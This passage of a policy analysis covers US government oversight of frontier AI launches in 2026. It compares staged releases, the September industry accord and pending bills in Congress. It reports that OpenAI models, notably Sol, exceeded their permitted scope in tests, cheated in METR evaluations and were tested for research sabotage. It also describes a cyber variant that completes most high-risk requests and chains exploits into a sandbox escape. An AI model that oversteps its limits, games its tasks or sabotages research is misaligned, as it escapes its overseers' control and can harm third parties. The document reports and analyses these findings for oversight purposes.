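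The staged launch of GPT-6 Astra looked a lot like the GPT-5.6 preview, but no report mentions a government request for it. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI staged the launch to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities first.

If officials had privately made a similar request in September, it would probably have become public. The press reported the June request a day before the launch, and OpenAI then confirmed it in its own announcement. By September, reporters were also looking for such requests.

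The government may still have reviewed Astra. A full 30-day review ending on 3 September would have had to begin on 4 August, the day officials presented the finished framework to companies. That is possible, but both sides would have had to start immediately under rules that participants still found unclear, so a shorter review seems more plausible.

Astra's first users were also better suited to the purpose of a head start, because they came through Daybreak, which exists for cybersecurity work. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI offered Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits. The June partners were existing business customers, and OpenAI never said what they did. But Astra's head start lasted only a few days, compared with 13 for the GPT-5.6 preview, so the protection for everyone else had to come mainly from the four weeks of extra work before the launch and the continuing limits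 on Astra's cyber functions.

### Other launches from August to November

The table compares the main launches. "None known" in the last column means no public account describes a government role in that launch.

| Model and launch date | Who limited access, and why | How long | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request, over cyber risks | 13 days | Asked for the limit, gave feedback on customers and tested the models |
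| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | OpenAI, because the model refuses far fewer risky requests | No end date announced | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI, after a possible Critical rating | Delayed in August, then limited for what OpenAI said would be days; no end date for the strongest cyber functions | OpenAI told officials about the delay |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | Nobody | No limit | None known |
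| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic, because the model has fewer safeguards | No end date announced | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | No general limit reported | Not applicable | None known |

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and trained it to find zero-days and combine them into exploits. In OpenAI's internal test of high-risk requests, such as getting round a login system, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while GPT-5.6 with its normal safeguards completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*. OpenAI also said its researchers had used the new model to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox.

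Only vetted security professionals in the higher tier of Daybreak could use this version, but everyone else could still buy ordinary GPT-5.6. OpenAI withheld only the riskier variant, as it had before the June request.

Anthropic took a similar approach in November, keeping the division it had used in June. It offered Fable to everyone and Mythos only to approved users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing security or biomedical work, including small security firms, could apply for Mythos, whereas outsiders had no way to apply for the GPT-5.6 preview.

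There are at least two possible reasons the government did not publicly repeat its request. Developers were already restricting the most dangerous functions, which left officials less to ask for. Officials may also have been examining models earlier and in private, as Anthropic had agreed to allow when the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If so, the review continued but was less visible. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, and both may be.

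The practice of holding back a whole family of models while officials looked at a list of customers seems to have ended. Four months of launches is a short record, though, and nothing in the framework, as reported, would stop officials from asking for this again.

### The September accord

On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order on AI and an agreement with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the agreement, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The agreement is separate from the August framework.

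The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent audits, and a board committee at each company to review progress. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In early December the companies agreed on a schedule, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their board reviews by the same date. The schedule has no deadline for the auditors to finish.

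The reported commitments concern how a company runs itself. None of them lets the government delay a launch or approve customers, so an accord like this would not have led to the GPT-5.6 preview. An auditor might find a model unsafe to release, but the company would still decide what to do.

The administration has not settled on a permanent approach. A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biology, and the control of models.

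### Did the June request address the right risk?

In July and August, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including Sol, had exceeded their permitted scope during tests (OpenAI, 2026; Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

The government reportedly made its June request because of a different danger, that people would use GPT-5.6 to attack others. Limiting the number of customers can reduce that danger for a while. It doesn't stop a model from overstepping its instructions inside a developer's or tester's own systems, where the model runs whether or not anyone can buy it, so even a much longer preview would not have prevented these incidents.

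Reviewers could have looked for the problem in June. METR had found an unusual amount of cheating by Sol, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested whether the model would sabotage research. CAISI may have run similar tests in private.

OpenAI later built a test for at least part of this behaviour, which measured whether a model would exceed its permitted limits when a task was very hard or impossible. When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The figure for Sol does not measure how often customers would see such behaviour, since they use the model with safeguards and mostly on easier tasks. Astra's perfect score is less impressive because OpenAI designed the test after the incidents and knew what it wanted Astra to avoid. Still, a test that separates two models this clearly would have been useful to officials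 deciding about GPT-5.6.

The worry about hacking was still reasonable, because a model that oversteps its limits can do more damage if it is also good at breaking into computers. Testers therefore need to measure both hacking skill and whether a model stays within its limits. The June request covered the first but left out the second, which turned out to be at least as urgent that summer.

Government policy still has gaps. The September accord calls for controls to keep models from hacking into systems, and the task force's report is to cover control of models. But the August framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios, and Congress has passed no law on the subject. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

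### What Congress could put in place of requests

Three main proposals were before Congress in early December, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

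| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | If it found a model dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any time before it gave approval, which every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | If a model seemed unacceptably dangerous |
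| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who would not need a licence | After showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the original **FRONTIER Act** with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Policy Gradients noted that it would also have overridden new state laws on several of these subjects. Trahan's revised version drops that provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

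Under the revised bill, OpenAI could probably have released all three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, after independent organisations had evaluated them much as METR and Irregular did at OpenAI's invitation. To step in, the government would have had to judge Sol itself dangerous. The ordinary procedure would not have involved the government choosing among OpenAI's customers.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would have changed the episode most. OpenAI could not legally have released GPT-5.6 without approval. If the law treated a limited preview as a release, even the 20 or so partners would have had to wait. The government accepted a general release after 13 days, so it might well have approved the models, but a formal application could have taken longer. OpenAI could have challenged a written refusal in court, whereas Lutnick's phone call gave it no decision to challenge.

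Hashim and colleagues write that this bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That description fits the GPT-5.6 release well but the later launches less well, because there is no public report that OpenAI or Anthropic needed approval for them.

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their draft SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before customers got it. Had it applied to GPT-5.6, they would have started earlier than the private testers did, and OpenAI would not have needed to fly experts to Washington to answer questions.

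Whether Sol would have passed depends on standards that do not exist yet. It depends especially on whether the government would have accepted fixes for the jailbreaks testers reported or required safeguards that also resist new ones.

This draft also comes closest to dealing with the summer's incidents. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and it would let the government require human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump had signed it on 2 June 2026 in place of his executive order, those parts would have started in December 2027, too late for GPT-5.6. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would have started almost at once, so in June 2026 the law would mainly have given Lutnick a clearer legal basis for stopping Sol.

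**Anthropic's draft** would have made a limit on GPT-5.6 hardest to impose. According to an October report in The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. That would have been difficult to prove for Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had lost two models to a one-day government order, so it had an obvious interest in requiring officials to go to court first.

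A new law would not automatically end informal requests. The Commerce Secretary could still call a chief executive, who would know that the department could use export controls unless Congress limited that power too. But a company with a legal route to release could refuse more easily, and officials would find it harder to justify a private request when they had a public procedure for the same purpose.

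None of the proposals had become law by 4 December, and passage looked far off. Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had a formal Republican backer. Trump continued to oppose legislation, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
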